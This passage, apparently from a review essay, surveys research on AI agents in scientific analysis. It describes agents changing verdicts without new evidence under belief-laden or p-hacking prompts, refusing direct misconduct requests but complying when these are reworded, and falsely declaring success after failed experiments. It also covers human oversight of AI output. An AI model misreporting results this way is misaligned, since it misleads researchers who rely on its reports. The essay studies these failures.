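Other experiments in which agents analyzed shared data found that a stated belief matters much less. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four models from Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family. The agents tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news have more consistent political views.

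Some prompts were neutral, and others described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible. Two more asked for support, one by telling the agent to look for supporting specifications within normal practice and the other by openly encouraging p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a significant result). The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the p-hacking prompt than with the "implausible" prompt, depending on the dataset. The difference between the "plausible" and "implausible" prompts was modest.

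An AI auditor read the full record of each run, where it could see searches and false statements that a reader of the report could not. It rejected between 21% and 23% of the analyses under the three milder prompts and between 53% and 57% under the two that included a request for support. Removing the rejected analyses reduced the effect of the prompts but did not eliminate it.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same immigration survey as Miao and colleagues. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each per prompt. One prompt began by telling the agent it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. This had no detectable effect on the average estimate, which went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. The number of runs in which the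 agent declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, but these increases could easily be due to chance.

Another prompt told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code declared support for the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 2 under the ordinary prompt, although its estimates hardly changed. Codex declared support in 5.

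Claude Code changed how it turned its estimates into a verdict. A run typically produced dozens of estimates, so the agent needed a rule for combining them, such as requiring a significant negative effect on at least four of six outcomes. Under the ordinary prompt, 10 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule that the agent had written in advance. Under the prompt asking for matching results, only 2 did. Twelve runs had no explicit rule in their plans, and at least 10 of those declared support. An evaluator would have needed to read both the tables of estimates and the conclusions to see that the verdicts had changed without a change in the evidence.

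Agents may also refuse an open request to cheat but accept the same request when it is worded differently. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Samuel Asher and colleagues gave two coding agents data from four published studies that had found little or no effect. The agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them misconduct. When the prompt presented a search through specifications as a way to report uncertainty, the agents ran the search and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was larger when the study design left more choices open.

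### Why the results differ

The three experiments on shared data gave the agents' beliefs in different ways and measured different things.

| Experiment | How the prompt gave the belief | What the researchers measured | Comparison | Effect of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | A paragraph, with a reminder in every round | One specification chosen from 100 | Two opposing beliefs | Clear gap on all four questions |
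| Bertran and colleagues | A description of the hypothesis as plausible or implausible | One main estimate and a verdict | Two opposing descriptions | Modest |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | One sentence | The average of all estimates, and a verdict | One belief and a neutral prompt | None detected |

Differences in the instructions are probably one reason the effects differ. An agent that receives ten reminders of its perspective is more strongly encouraged to use it than an agent that reads one sentence at the start. An ordinary request that mentions the expected answer in passing is closer to the prompts that had little effect. But a scientist who objects to each unwelcome result over a long conversation is also giving reminders, and may get an effect closer to the one Miao and colleagues found.

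The agents also had different amounts of freedom. Miao and colleagues required agents to vary their specifications over ten rounds and then make a single final choice, which gave a belief many chances to influence the result. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all of an agent's estimates, so their main measure would not detect bias in choosing a single estimate. It should still have detected biased exploration, but it didn't. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate, but this alone cannot explain their smaller effect, because Miao and colleagues found similar gaps after doing the same.

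If two opposing beliefs have equal influence, the gap between their results should be about twice the gap between those of one belief and a neutral prompt. With only 20 runs for each prompt, Alizadeh and colleagues could have missed a small shift.

The results also depend on the model, since Codex barely responded to an instruction that reversed most of Claude Code's verdicts. A newer model is not necessarily safer, as the Claude model that changed its verdicts was newer than the one Miao and colleagues used. Nobody has varied the instruction, the freedom and the model separately within one experiment, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Repeating the forking-paths experiment without the reminders, and then without the forced final choice, would help settle this.

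### Statistical reports under pressure

An agent can misreport data even when it has no choice of analysis. Balani and Panda gave a model a fixed statistical summary, one of four they had invented, and asked it to explain what the results showed. Four different prompts asked for a neutral account, an honest one, a brutally critical one, or the strongest case that the findings were important. They collected 30 responses for each combination of summary and prompt, or 480 in total, and another AI model compared each response with the correct interpretation.

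| What the data showed | Neutral | Honest | Brutally critical | Strongest positive case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| An apparent effect with another explanation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, in a large enough study | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| No clear effect, in a study too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

The percentages are the share of responses that reached a wrong conclusion. Under the critical prompt, the model usually gave reasons to doubt a real effect. A scientist who asks for harsh criticism to avoid flattery may therefore get unwarranted doubt instead.

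Most of the responses counted in the 100% said that the small study had shown there was no effect, when the study could not distinguish no effect from one it had missed. These responses were overconfident, but they did not flatter the user, who had hoped for a positive effect.

The model changed its tone more often than it changed the facts. When asked for the strongest positive case about a large study that found no effect, it kept the facts right in every response, but 90% of the responses used more positive or more negative language than a neutral account would. An evaluator could therefore get the wrong impression from a report that contains no false statements.

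The scoring was less precise than the percentages make it appear. The AI judge was supposed to mark "tone only" when the facts were right, but in two combinations it marked nearly every response as wrong in both fact and tone. The 30 responses for each combination were also all about the same summary, so they show how consistently the model handled that summary but not how it would handle other studies.

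### Pseudoscientific premises

A scientist's hypothesis is usually at least possible, but *PseudoBench* (2026) tested agents on impossible claims, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine. It gave seven agent systems 200 pseudoscientific claims with supposed evidence and asked for complete research papers supporting them. The systems took about 3.5 to 14 minutes per paper and openly refused at most 4% of the tasks.

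The best system scored 27.4% for "resistance", which is 100 minus the average score for quality, agreement with the claim and persuasiveness. A paper would therefore lose points for being well written even if it rejected the claim.

The original prompt also asked for support, so much of the agreement may have come from following that instruction. With a neutral prompt, the share of Codex's papers that rejected the claim rose from 7% to 48.5%. *PseudoBench* counts the other 51.5% as supporting pseudoscience, but some of those papers may have weakened the claim without rejecting it outright, because a paper counted as a rejection only if it received the lowest of five scores for preserving the claim. Even so, the agent did not reliably challenge an impossible premise when given a neutral request.

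Agents preserved false claims about physics, engineering and earth science more faithfully than false claims about mathematics or mysticism. *PseudoBench* offers the explanation that agents can check mathematics directly and mystical claims do not look like science, while false claims about the physical world come with familiar formulas and experiments. If so, agents are least likely to object to the false claims that evaluators would also find hardest to recognise.

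### Agents that report success after failed experiments

People who ask for an experiment usually hope that it will work, so a false report of success often matches what they expected. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) used AI agents to attempt four machine-learning papers, and three of the attempts failed. The agents repeatedly declared success despite obvious failures in the results. They also exaggerated their contributions, for example by calling the work "the first ever paper" in its area.

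Trehan and Chopra traced part of the problem to how one agent passed information to the next. The agent that evaluated an experiment read a summary written while the experiment was running, not the raw logs. An optimistic description could therefore reach the final paper without anyone comparing it with the data. They suspect that RLHF causes the optimism, but they did not test this, and they observed only four projects, with models from 2025.

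Larger counts show that the behaviour is common:

- *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study of ten models in Claude Code. Of 849 failed runs, 641 (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete.
- *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although verification confirmed none of them. The gap closed only when the system had built-in checks that the agent had to pass.
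- *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a study with 114 failures of research integrity. Most involved work that the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its own records.
- *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test that deliberately put agents in situations where honesty and finishing the task conflicted. In 34.2% of 231 runs, the agent failed or produced flawed work.

The 75.5% covers only runs that had already failed, and the 34.2% comes from situations designed to tempt the agent, so neither is an estimate of how often an ordinary report is false. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) nevertheless found similar problems in ordinary research tasks. Three leading agents, working in 13 areas of computer science, routinely failed to plan, run and faithfully report their experiments.

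False reports of success are hard to detect from the paper alone. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an audit in which half the cases were sound and half were flawed, so guessing would be right half the time. Auditors were right in 53.7% of cases when they had only the manuscript and in 81.5% when they also had files from the research process.

None of these studies shows that the agents were trying to match a particular user's expectation. An agent might report success because it lost track of an error, or because most papers in its training data report successful experiments. To test for sycophancy, an experimenter would have to tell some agents that the user hopes a method works and others that the user hopes it fails, then see whether the false reports change to match.

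Agents can also abandon an attractive claim. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined the code and the raw record of model calls behind two AI-written papers and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. The agents had started with more marketable claims and replaced them with negative results. Seven of 11 people surveyed for the study had thought the agent would cherry-pick results or p-hack. Some collaborators worried instead that the agents had settled on a negative result too early.

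## Experiments on people judging AI output

An AI report that matches its user's beliefs does harm only if someone accepts it. Many researchers have studied how people judge AI output, but few have asked anyone to judge a scientific result. Participants mostly rated research ideas, compared short texts or answered ordinary questions. Some of these experiments concern expectations about the claim, others expectations about its source, and several mix the two.

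### Scientists rating hypotheses about their own work

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, to rate AI-generated hypotheses. For each paper, they gave AI models the puzzle it addressed and some background, but not the authors' own hypotheses. The 26 models then proposed their own. Each scientist rated five of these from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

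Bao and colleagues used software to measure how close in meaning each AI hypothesis was to the author's own, with identical texts scoring 1. They compared hypotheses rated by the same author, so authors who gave everything high marks could not distort the result.

| Rating | Coefficient for resemblance | Change if resemblance rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being true | 3.42 | +0.34 points |
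| Feasibility | 2.29 | +0.23 points |
| Willingness to pursue | 1.28 | +0.13 points |
| Novelty | −3.15 | −0.32 points |

The coefficient for willingness already takes the other three ratings into account. An author was therefore more willing to pursue the more familiar of two hypotheses even if she had rated them equally novel, feasible and probable. Resemblance also affected willingness indirectly, because authors preferred hypotheses they thought were probable. Each extra point for probability raised willingness by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. A rough estimate of the total effect is:

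1.28 + (0.31 × 3.42) + (0.13 × 2.29) − (0.12 × 3.15) ≈ 2.3

None of this proves bias, because the author's own idea may be right. These were empirical papers, so the authors had normally tested their hypotheses before they saw the AI's. A biologist who has spent three years showing that a protein slows cell division should consider an AI hypothesis that matches her finding more probable than one that contradicts it. She also already has the equipment to test the matching hypothesis, and she is correct that it is not new.

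The extra willingness is harder to justify in this way, because it remained when the other ratings were equal. But a scientist may have good practical reasons to prefer a project that builds on her last one, and Bao and colleagues note that willingness may reflect personal resources and constraints. To show bias, researchers would need to test the hypotheses or have independent experts with the same knowledge rate them. If authors overrated hypotheses that resembled their own more than the experts did, bias would be a better explanation.

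### Few null hypotheses and lenient AI judges

The hypotheses were also one-sided, in that few predicted the absence of an effect that other people expect. Null hypotheses of this kind appeared in 0.8% of the papers, and every model proposed them less often than that. For 90.6% of the papers that contained one, no model proposed one. A scientist who gets her ideas from these models will therefore rarely see a suggestion that an effect she expects is absent.

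Sycophancy is one possible cause, but models not yet trained on human preferences did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. The models may instead have learned from a literature that publishes few null results. Bao and colleagues also examined 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with at least one statement of no effect had been rising, but it fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They could not show that AI caused the change. When they had a model polish 100,000 older abstracts, the share of null statements stayed the same.

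AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. Bao and colleagues gave three models from 2025 the same instructions and rating scale. On every measure, the correlation between each model's ratings and the scientists' was 0.35 or lower, so the AI ratings accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the human ones. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the models rated nearly everything a little above the middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores made little difference.

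Two of the models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 and by 6.67 to 4.36. The scientists rated only the AI hypotheses, so their ratings can't confirm or refute this ranking.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI ratings of 70 one-page research proposals from student teams, some of which had used AI. Human reviewers gave the two kinds of team almost the same scores on average, while GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave AI-assisted proposals higher scores. The two kinds of team worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so their proposals may have differed in difficulty. That alone would not explain GPT-4.1's higher scores for AI-assisted proposals, because the human reviewers read the same proposals and found no advantage.

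Bao and colleagues also trained a model on the scientists' own ratings. In 62% to 69% of biology pairs, depending on the measure, it chose the hypothesis that a scientist had rated higher. A judge trained this way should match human taste better, but it will also learn any bias in the ratings.

### Checking the answers of a mostly reliable AI

The scientists in that survey already had beliefs about the subject. An evaluator can also get an expectation from the AI's answer and then look for evidence with that answer in mind. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confirmation Bias* as part of research on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people check the work of AI systems more capable than themselves.

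The participants were 106 freelancers in the UK, most of whom were not experts in the subjects tested. Each answered 48 questions, with two possible answers per question, about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and an invented language called Lojban. Participants first estimated the probability that each answer was right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, and gave a new estimate. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI, and gave a third estimate. Participants were told in the instructions that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly.

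After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence grew less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to tell the difference. But their final answers were right only 73% or 74% of the time, depending on the group, about the same as if they had accepted every answer the AI gave.

Good research should on average make people less confident in a wrong answer. Suppose an evaluator finds support for the AI's answer 80% of the time when that answer is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. Finding support has a likelihood ratio of 2 (0.8/0.4), so it should double her odds that the answer is right. Finding no support has a ratio of one-third (0.2/0.6), so it should cut those odds to a third. The table shows the average change in the natural logarithm of her odds, which is positive when her confidence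 grows.

| How she treats a search that finds no support | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence against the answer | +0.33 | −0.38 |
| As no evidence either way | +0.55 | +0.28 |

In the second row, as in the experiment, her confidence grows whether the AI is right or wrong, but it grows less when the AI is wrong. Some participants seem to have gone further and treated a lack of contrary evidence as support. One of them, who had become more confident in a wrong answer, explained that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". A search that finds no error is weak evidence that the answer is right if the person had little chance of finding one, as is likely for a layperson with 20 minutes to research a question about surgery.

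Other explanations are possible. Participants may have been too cautious when they first saw the AI's answer, then moved closer to its 75% accuracy rate as they had more time to think. The details that caused GPT-4 to get 12 questions wrong may also have made online sources misleading. Recchia and colleagues had no group that did the research without seeing the AI's answer, so they could not measure how much seeing it changed what people found.

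As a possible remedy, half of the participants received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The questions did not make them more accurate. Their confidence in wrong answers grew as much as the other group's, while their confidence in right answers grew less. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its research questions would probably help a layperson find the right one.

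### Earlier experiments with AI advice

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people each discuss four questions with GPT-3.5, an even older model. Participants were right 55% of the time before discussing a question. On average, the discussion multiplied the odds they gave the AI's original answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an extended version of the paper, gives the details.

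Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those who did not read the arguments and 75% for the AI alone. Reading both arguments made people move less towards the AI's answer and improved their accuracy when the AI was wrong. It did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, so lower accuracy when the AI was right may have offset some of that gain.

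Each of the 192 participants had one question that the AI had originally got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the AI gave the right answer this time. In another 40, participants got the AI to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Questioning an AI can therefore reveal errors, but it did so in only about a fifth of the 192 cases.

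These results are less encouraging than those of a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. This suggests that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

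A person can do well by answering the questions she knows and accepting the AI's answers on the rest, without checking its reasoning. Suppose she knows 30% of the answers, and the AI gets 60% right whether she knows them or not. Together they will get 30% + (70% × 60%) = 72%. If the AI improves to 95%, the pair will get 96.5%, and she will add only 1.5 percentage points. This strategy doesn't catch the AI's errors on questions she can't answer, where scalable oversight matters most.

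The message counts are only indirect evidence of this strategy, because people may also have longer conversations about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues did not find the same pattern in the other half of Bowman's experiment, where people had five minutes to answer questions about long stories and could not have known the answers in advance.

A better display of an agent's work can also raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes experiments in which people checked an AI agent that used a computer to answer questions. A new interface showed them what the task required and what the agent had assumed. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

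All of these experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could identify misplaced confidence, which is much harder with a new scientific result. The participants were rarely experts, and the models in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues are several generations old. A current model would make fewer mistakes on such questions, but a layperson might find the remaining mistakes harder to notice.

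### Labels and attitudes to AI

An evaluator may also judge a claim by who or what produced it. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2025) asked people to compare AI and human versions of rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive texts. Without labels, people could not tell which was which. When they saw labels, they preferred the text marked as human by more than 30% on the study's preference score. They still did so when the researchers swapped the labels, so the quality of the writing can't explain their preference.

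There is less evidence about scientific writing. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), Hazra, Majumder and colleagues had researchers edit abstracts written by people or by AI, then asked other experts to accept or reject the edited versions. These experts did not know the source of the abstracts, and the source made no difference to their decisions. Only some of the editors saw labels identifying the source. Editors without labels changed the human abstracts more than the AI ones. With labels, the difference largely disappeared, mainly because editors changed the human abstracts less.

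Hazra and colleagues also cite experiments by Fiedler and Döpke with texts from German theses. Evaluators preferred the same text when it was labeled as human-written, even if the label was false. These experiments are closer to academic reviewing, but they don't show whether an AI label makes reviewers check a result's methods more carefully.

In the survey by Bao and colleagues, every scientist knew that AI had written the hypotheses. Highly cited scientists rated the hypotheses just as novel, feasible and probable as other scientists did, but were slightly less willing to pursue them. They may have been reluctant to use ideas from AI, or had enough projects of their own. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody rated the same hypotheses labeled as human-written.

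Attitudes to AI can also affect whether people notice errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked numbers that an AI had extracted from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports, and either accepted each number or flagged it as wrong. A week earlier, some of them had answered questions about their attitudes to AI. These attitudes predicted performance better than any demographic factor. Sceptics found errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong numbers.

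The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so sceptics may have been more careful people. Their advantage may also depend on the number of errors. Someone who flags many numbers will do well when many are wrong and badly when nearly all are right, so an evaluator who distrusts AI may not be a better judge of a highly reliable agent.

The experiment randomly assigned some of the working conditions. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. Some participants had to type in the correct number whenever they flagged an error, and they flagged fewer errors and accepted more wrong numbers than the others. In research review, too, objecting takes more work than accepting, since a reviewer can accept a result in a sentence but usually has to explain an objection.

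The AI's first three tables were all correct for some participants and all contained errors for others. This also had little effect on how people checked later tables, which is some evidence against the idea that a few good results make people careless. But three tables is a short record compared with months of working with the same agent. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* also had the correct number in front of them, so carelessness was probably the main obstacle to catching errors.

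### The AI Scientist's workshop papers

Blind peer review removes the source label, at least in principle. The AI Scientist, a system developed by the Japanese company Sakana AI and academic collaborators, writes machine-learning papers from the initial idea to the final text. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report submitting three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones.

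One AI-generated paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance. The team withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted.

This was a real peer-review process, but it was an easy test. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three ordinary papers would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³). The team also picked three of about 40 AI-generated ideas, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best paper from each set (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Scientist-v2*). They wanted to know whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often.

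The accepted paper reported that a method for helping AI models handle new combinations of familiar elements had not worked. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", asked for negative results, so this was the kind of finding its reviewers hoped to see. One wrote that the paper "greatly contributes to the workshops theme". Nobody recorded whether the reviewers had also expected the method to fail before they read the paper.

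The team examined the code and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. This is a serious problem for a study of how models handle new examples, because a model may have memorized the examples that appear in both sets. Neither of the two reviews that Yamada and colleagues published mentions the overlap. The reviewers asked instead for a clearer explanation of the method and for tests on other kinds of models. Reviewers might also have missed this error in a paper written by humans.

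The experiment does not show how the warning about AI affected the reviewers. They may have read all 43 papers more suspiciously, or forgotten the warning. Measuring its effect would require a group of reviewers who received no warning, and it would help to ask each reviewer which papers they thought AI had written. Yamada and colleagues also say that reviewers learned of the experiment only after the review, presumably meaning its details, since they had already been warned about AI.

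The team also built an AI reviewer. Its balanced accuracy, which gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight, was 66% on papers from 2025, the same as for human reviewers at another conference. But the AI reviewer was more lenient. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers, and it rejected 17% of the accepted papers, compared with 52%. The AI judges that Bao and colleagues tested also tended to avoid low ratings.

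### When the original authors judge an agent's attempt

Reviewers with only a few hours may not know enough about a subject to find a subtle error, so the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* used reviewers who had already worked on the same questions. The researchers took questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent for six days, with $3,000 to spend on AI model use. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's work. One gave it 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

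These reviewers had strong expectations of both kinds, because they knew that AI had written the papers and had spent months developing their own answers. They also coauthored the case studies. The core team disclosed that some members were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without human help, so a poor result agreed with what those members already believed.

The reviewers did find the agents' first hypotheses reasonable, and noted that these resembled their own early ideas. As with the scientists surveyed by Bao and colleagues, their approval could reflect a preference for the familiar or a correct judgement by people who knew the subject well.

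Other evidence makes bias an unlikely explanation for the rejections. The agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and they raised many of the same criticisms, such as hand-picked test cases. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, which anyone could check. But the AI reviewers might have rejected any paper, and the study didn't test them on a good one. Independent experts could settle whether bias explains the rejections by reviewing the agents' papers alongside the original papers without knowing which were which.

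### How stable a scientist's ratings are

Even an unbiased evaluator may rate the same work differently on another day. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), Zhang, Wang and Chen had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas came from AI. The seventh came from a published paper and was the same both times, but participants did not know it would be repeated.

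The repeated idea scored an average of 0.44 points higher the second time, on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so scientists' standards may not have shifted at all. The evidence is clearer that individual ratings were noisy. The reliability score was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between the two occasions. One person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that her opinion had changed.

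This noise can make an AI system seem to improve. After the first round, the researchers used the ratings to select AI ideas that each participant should like better. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher, but the score for the repeated human idea, which had not changed, rose by 0.44. After subtracting each participant's change on the repeated idea, the estimated effect was a loss of 0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so a small real improvement is still possible. Without the repeated idea, the study would have reported the 0.29 points as progress.

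Participants gave about the same relative weight to qualities such as originality and clarity on both occasions, so their priorities seem to have been more stable than their scores. Anyone comparing ratings of AI work from different months should include some of the same items each time and not draw conclusions from a single evaluator's change of mind.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have shown evaluators the same AI-produced scientific result and randomly varied whether it agreed with a belief they had already recorded. The closest may be an experiment cited in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), in which participants gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates when these matched their own initial errors. Judging an estimate is simpler than judging a research report, which also has methods, data and perhaps code to check.

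Recchia and colleagues have some of the data needed for a related test. Their participants recorded a belief before they saw the AI's answer, so researchers could compare cases where the two agreed with cases where they differed. But most participants knew little about the topics, and their first beliefs were probably weak. A scientist who has defended a theory for ten years might behave differently.

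A better experiment would use a question that divides experts, such as whether immigration reduces support for welfare. Several weeks beforehand, the researchers would ask evaluators about their beliefs on many topics, so that the purpose was not obvious. Each evaluator would later receive an AI agent's report with its data and code. A randomly chosen half would see a negative effect, and the rest would see a positive one. Because each version would match some evaluators' beliefs and contradict others', a general preference for one result would be less likely to be mistaken for confirmation bias.

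The two versions need the same methods. Researchers could take one analysis and reverse the direction of the effect in the data, tables and text, much as Mahoney did with his groups of children. They could also have agents with opposing beliefs write the reports, as Miao and colleagues did. Expert reviewers passed most of the reports in that study. Reports written this way would be more realistic, but they would differ in their methods as well as their results, so evaluators could have good reasons to prefer one.

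*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) planted 36 errors in a paper written by an AI agent, then gave machine-learning researchers the paper, its code, and an hour to find the errors. Some participants also had an AI agent to help with the audit. Repeating this test with two versions of a paper that contain the same planted errors but report opposite results would show whether people search less carefully when they like the conclusion.

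Researchers should record how long each evaluator spends on the report, which files she opens, which errors she finds and how sure she is that she checked it thoroughly. They could also randomly label the report as the work of a person or an AI, to see whether the label changes how closely people check welcome and unwelcome results.

The experiment does not need to be very large. If 50% of evaluators would find a particular error in the unwelcome version and 30% would find it in the welcome one, about 90 evaluators per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether the source label changes that difference would take many more evaluators.

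## Two disputed results: an automated laboratory and a physics calculation

In two cases, experts found errors in AI-produced results that had looked right. Outside chemists challenged the published claims of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California. The physicist Matthew Schwartz found errors in an AI model's calculation before he published it.

### How A-Lab made and identified powders

A-Lab, a project led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

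The researchers took their targets from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. They chose compounds that were predicted to be stable or nearly stable but did not appear in the main catalogue of known inorganic crystals. The predicted stability gave them a theoretical reason to expect each target to form.

Machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of starting powders for each target. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and placed it in an X-ray machine. X-rays scatter from the regularly spaced atoms in a crystal and produce peaks at certain angles. The angles and heights of the peaks depend on the types of atoms and their positions.

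Software then identified the product in two steps. A neural network compared the measured peaks with simulated patterns for the target and for known crystals made of the same elements. Another program checked the answer by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts an assumed structure, for instance by changing the spacing of its atoms, until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The developers had trained this program by rewarding it for a closer fit, regardless of whether a different structure would fit equally well.

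If the target seemed to make up more than half of the sample, A-Lab counted a success and stopped. Otherwise it tried another recipe. It tried 353 recipes in all, about six per target. This is a sensible way to find a recipe, but it also gives the software several chances to make a mistake. Suppose a target never forms, and the software has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting it after each attempt. Six independent attempts would produce at least one false success 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶).

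### One compound with two explanations

Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the X-ray analysis on social media. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others on a full critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials.

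Their main argument is clearest for one compound, MgTi₂NiO₆. The predicted crystal is what crystallographers call ordered, meaning that magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate positions in a regular arrangement. But in 2005 chemists had already described a compound with the same elements in the same proportions. That compound is disordered, meaning that magnesium and nickel share the same positions at random.

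The ordered and disordered versions produce peaks at the same angles, and their heights differ only very slightly. Leeman and colleagues fitted A-Lab's measured pattern adequately with the known disordered compound and a 2% impurity of nickel oxide. The good fit to the ordered version was therefore no reason to prefer it over the disordered one.

The table applies Bayes' rule to this problem with invented probabilities.

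| What the robots made | Probability before the X-ray | Chance of a good fit to the prediction | Probability after a good fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted ordered compound | 30% | 95% | 37% |
| The known disordered compound | 50% | 95% | 62% |
| Neither | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The good fit almost rules out "neither", but the known compound is still more likely than the predicted one. An evaluator who never thought of the known compound would divide her belief between the other two rows, and the same measurement would raise her probability for the predicted compound from 60% to 97%.

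Leeman and colleagues call this a positive testing strategy, which means searching only for evidence that confirms a hypothesis. They describe its inappropriate use as a well-known cognitive bias. People make the same mistake in the 2, 4, 6 puzzle. The critics recommend comparing the data with every known material that could realistically have formed, including unreacted starting powders.

They found at least one problem in 35 of the 36 compounds that A-Lab had classed as full successes. In 24 cases there was no evidence for the predicted order, and in 18 the fit was very poor. Three compounds were already in the catalogue. In eight cases, the A-Lab team had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted. For example, the predicted ordered form of Mg₃NiO₄ should have produced extra peaks, which were missing, and the team's file contained a disordered structure instead. Szymanski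 and colleagues openly stated that when a fit was poor and they suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version of the target and still counted a match as a success.

The critique is also limited because it relies on measurements reconstructed from published graphs and does not include a full alternative analysis for every compound. The critics also accept that other recipes might produce the predicted ordered compounds.

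### The reply and the correction

In December 2023, Ceder posted additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World (2024), he agreed that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The journal *Nature* later published a formal correction. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, report that they reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and upheld 36 of 40 reported successes. They judged the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that they had mistakenly included in the training data, which is why the totals are now 40 successes and 57 targets. Reviewers assessed the new analysis. (These 36 compounds are not the same set as the 36 full successes in the critique.)

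The correction also says that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The paper was first titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, but "novel" has since been changed to "inorganic". A summary line in the PubMed Central copy still claims 41 novel compounds.

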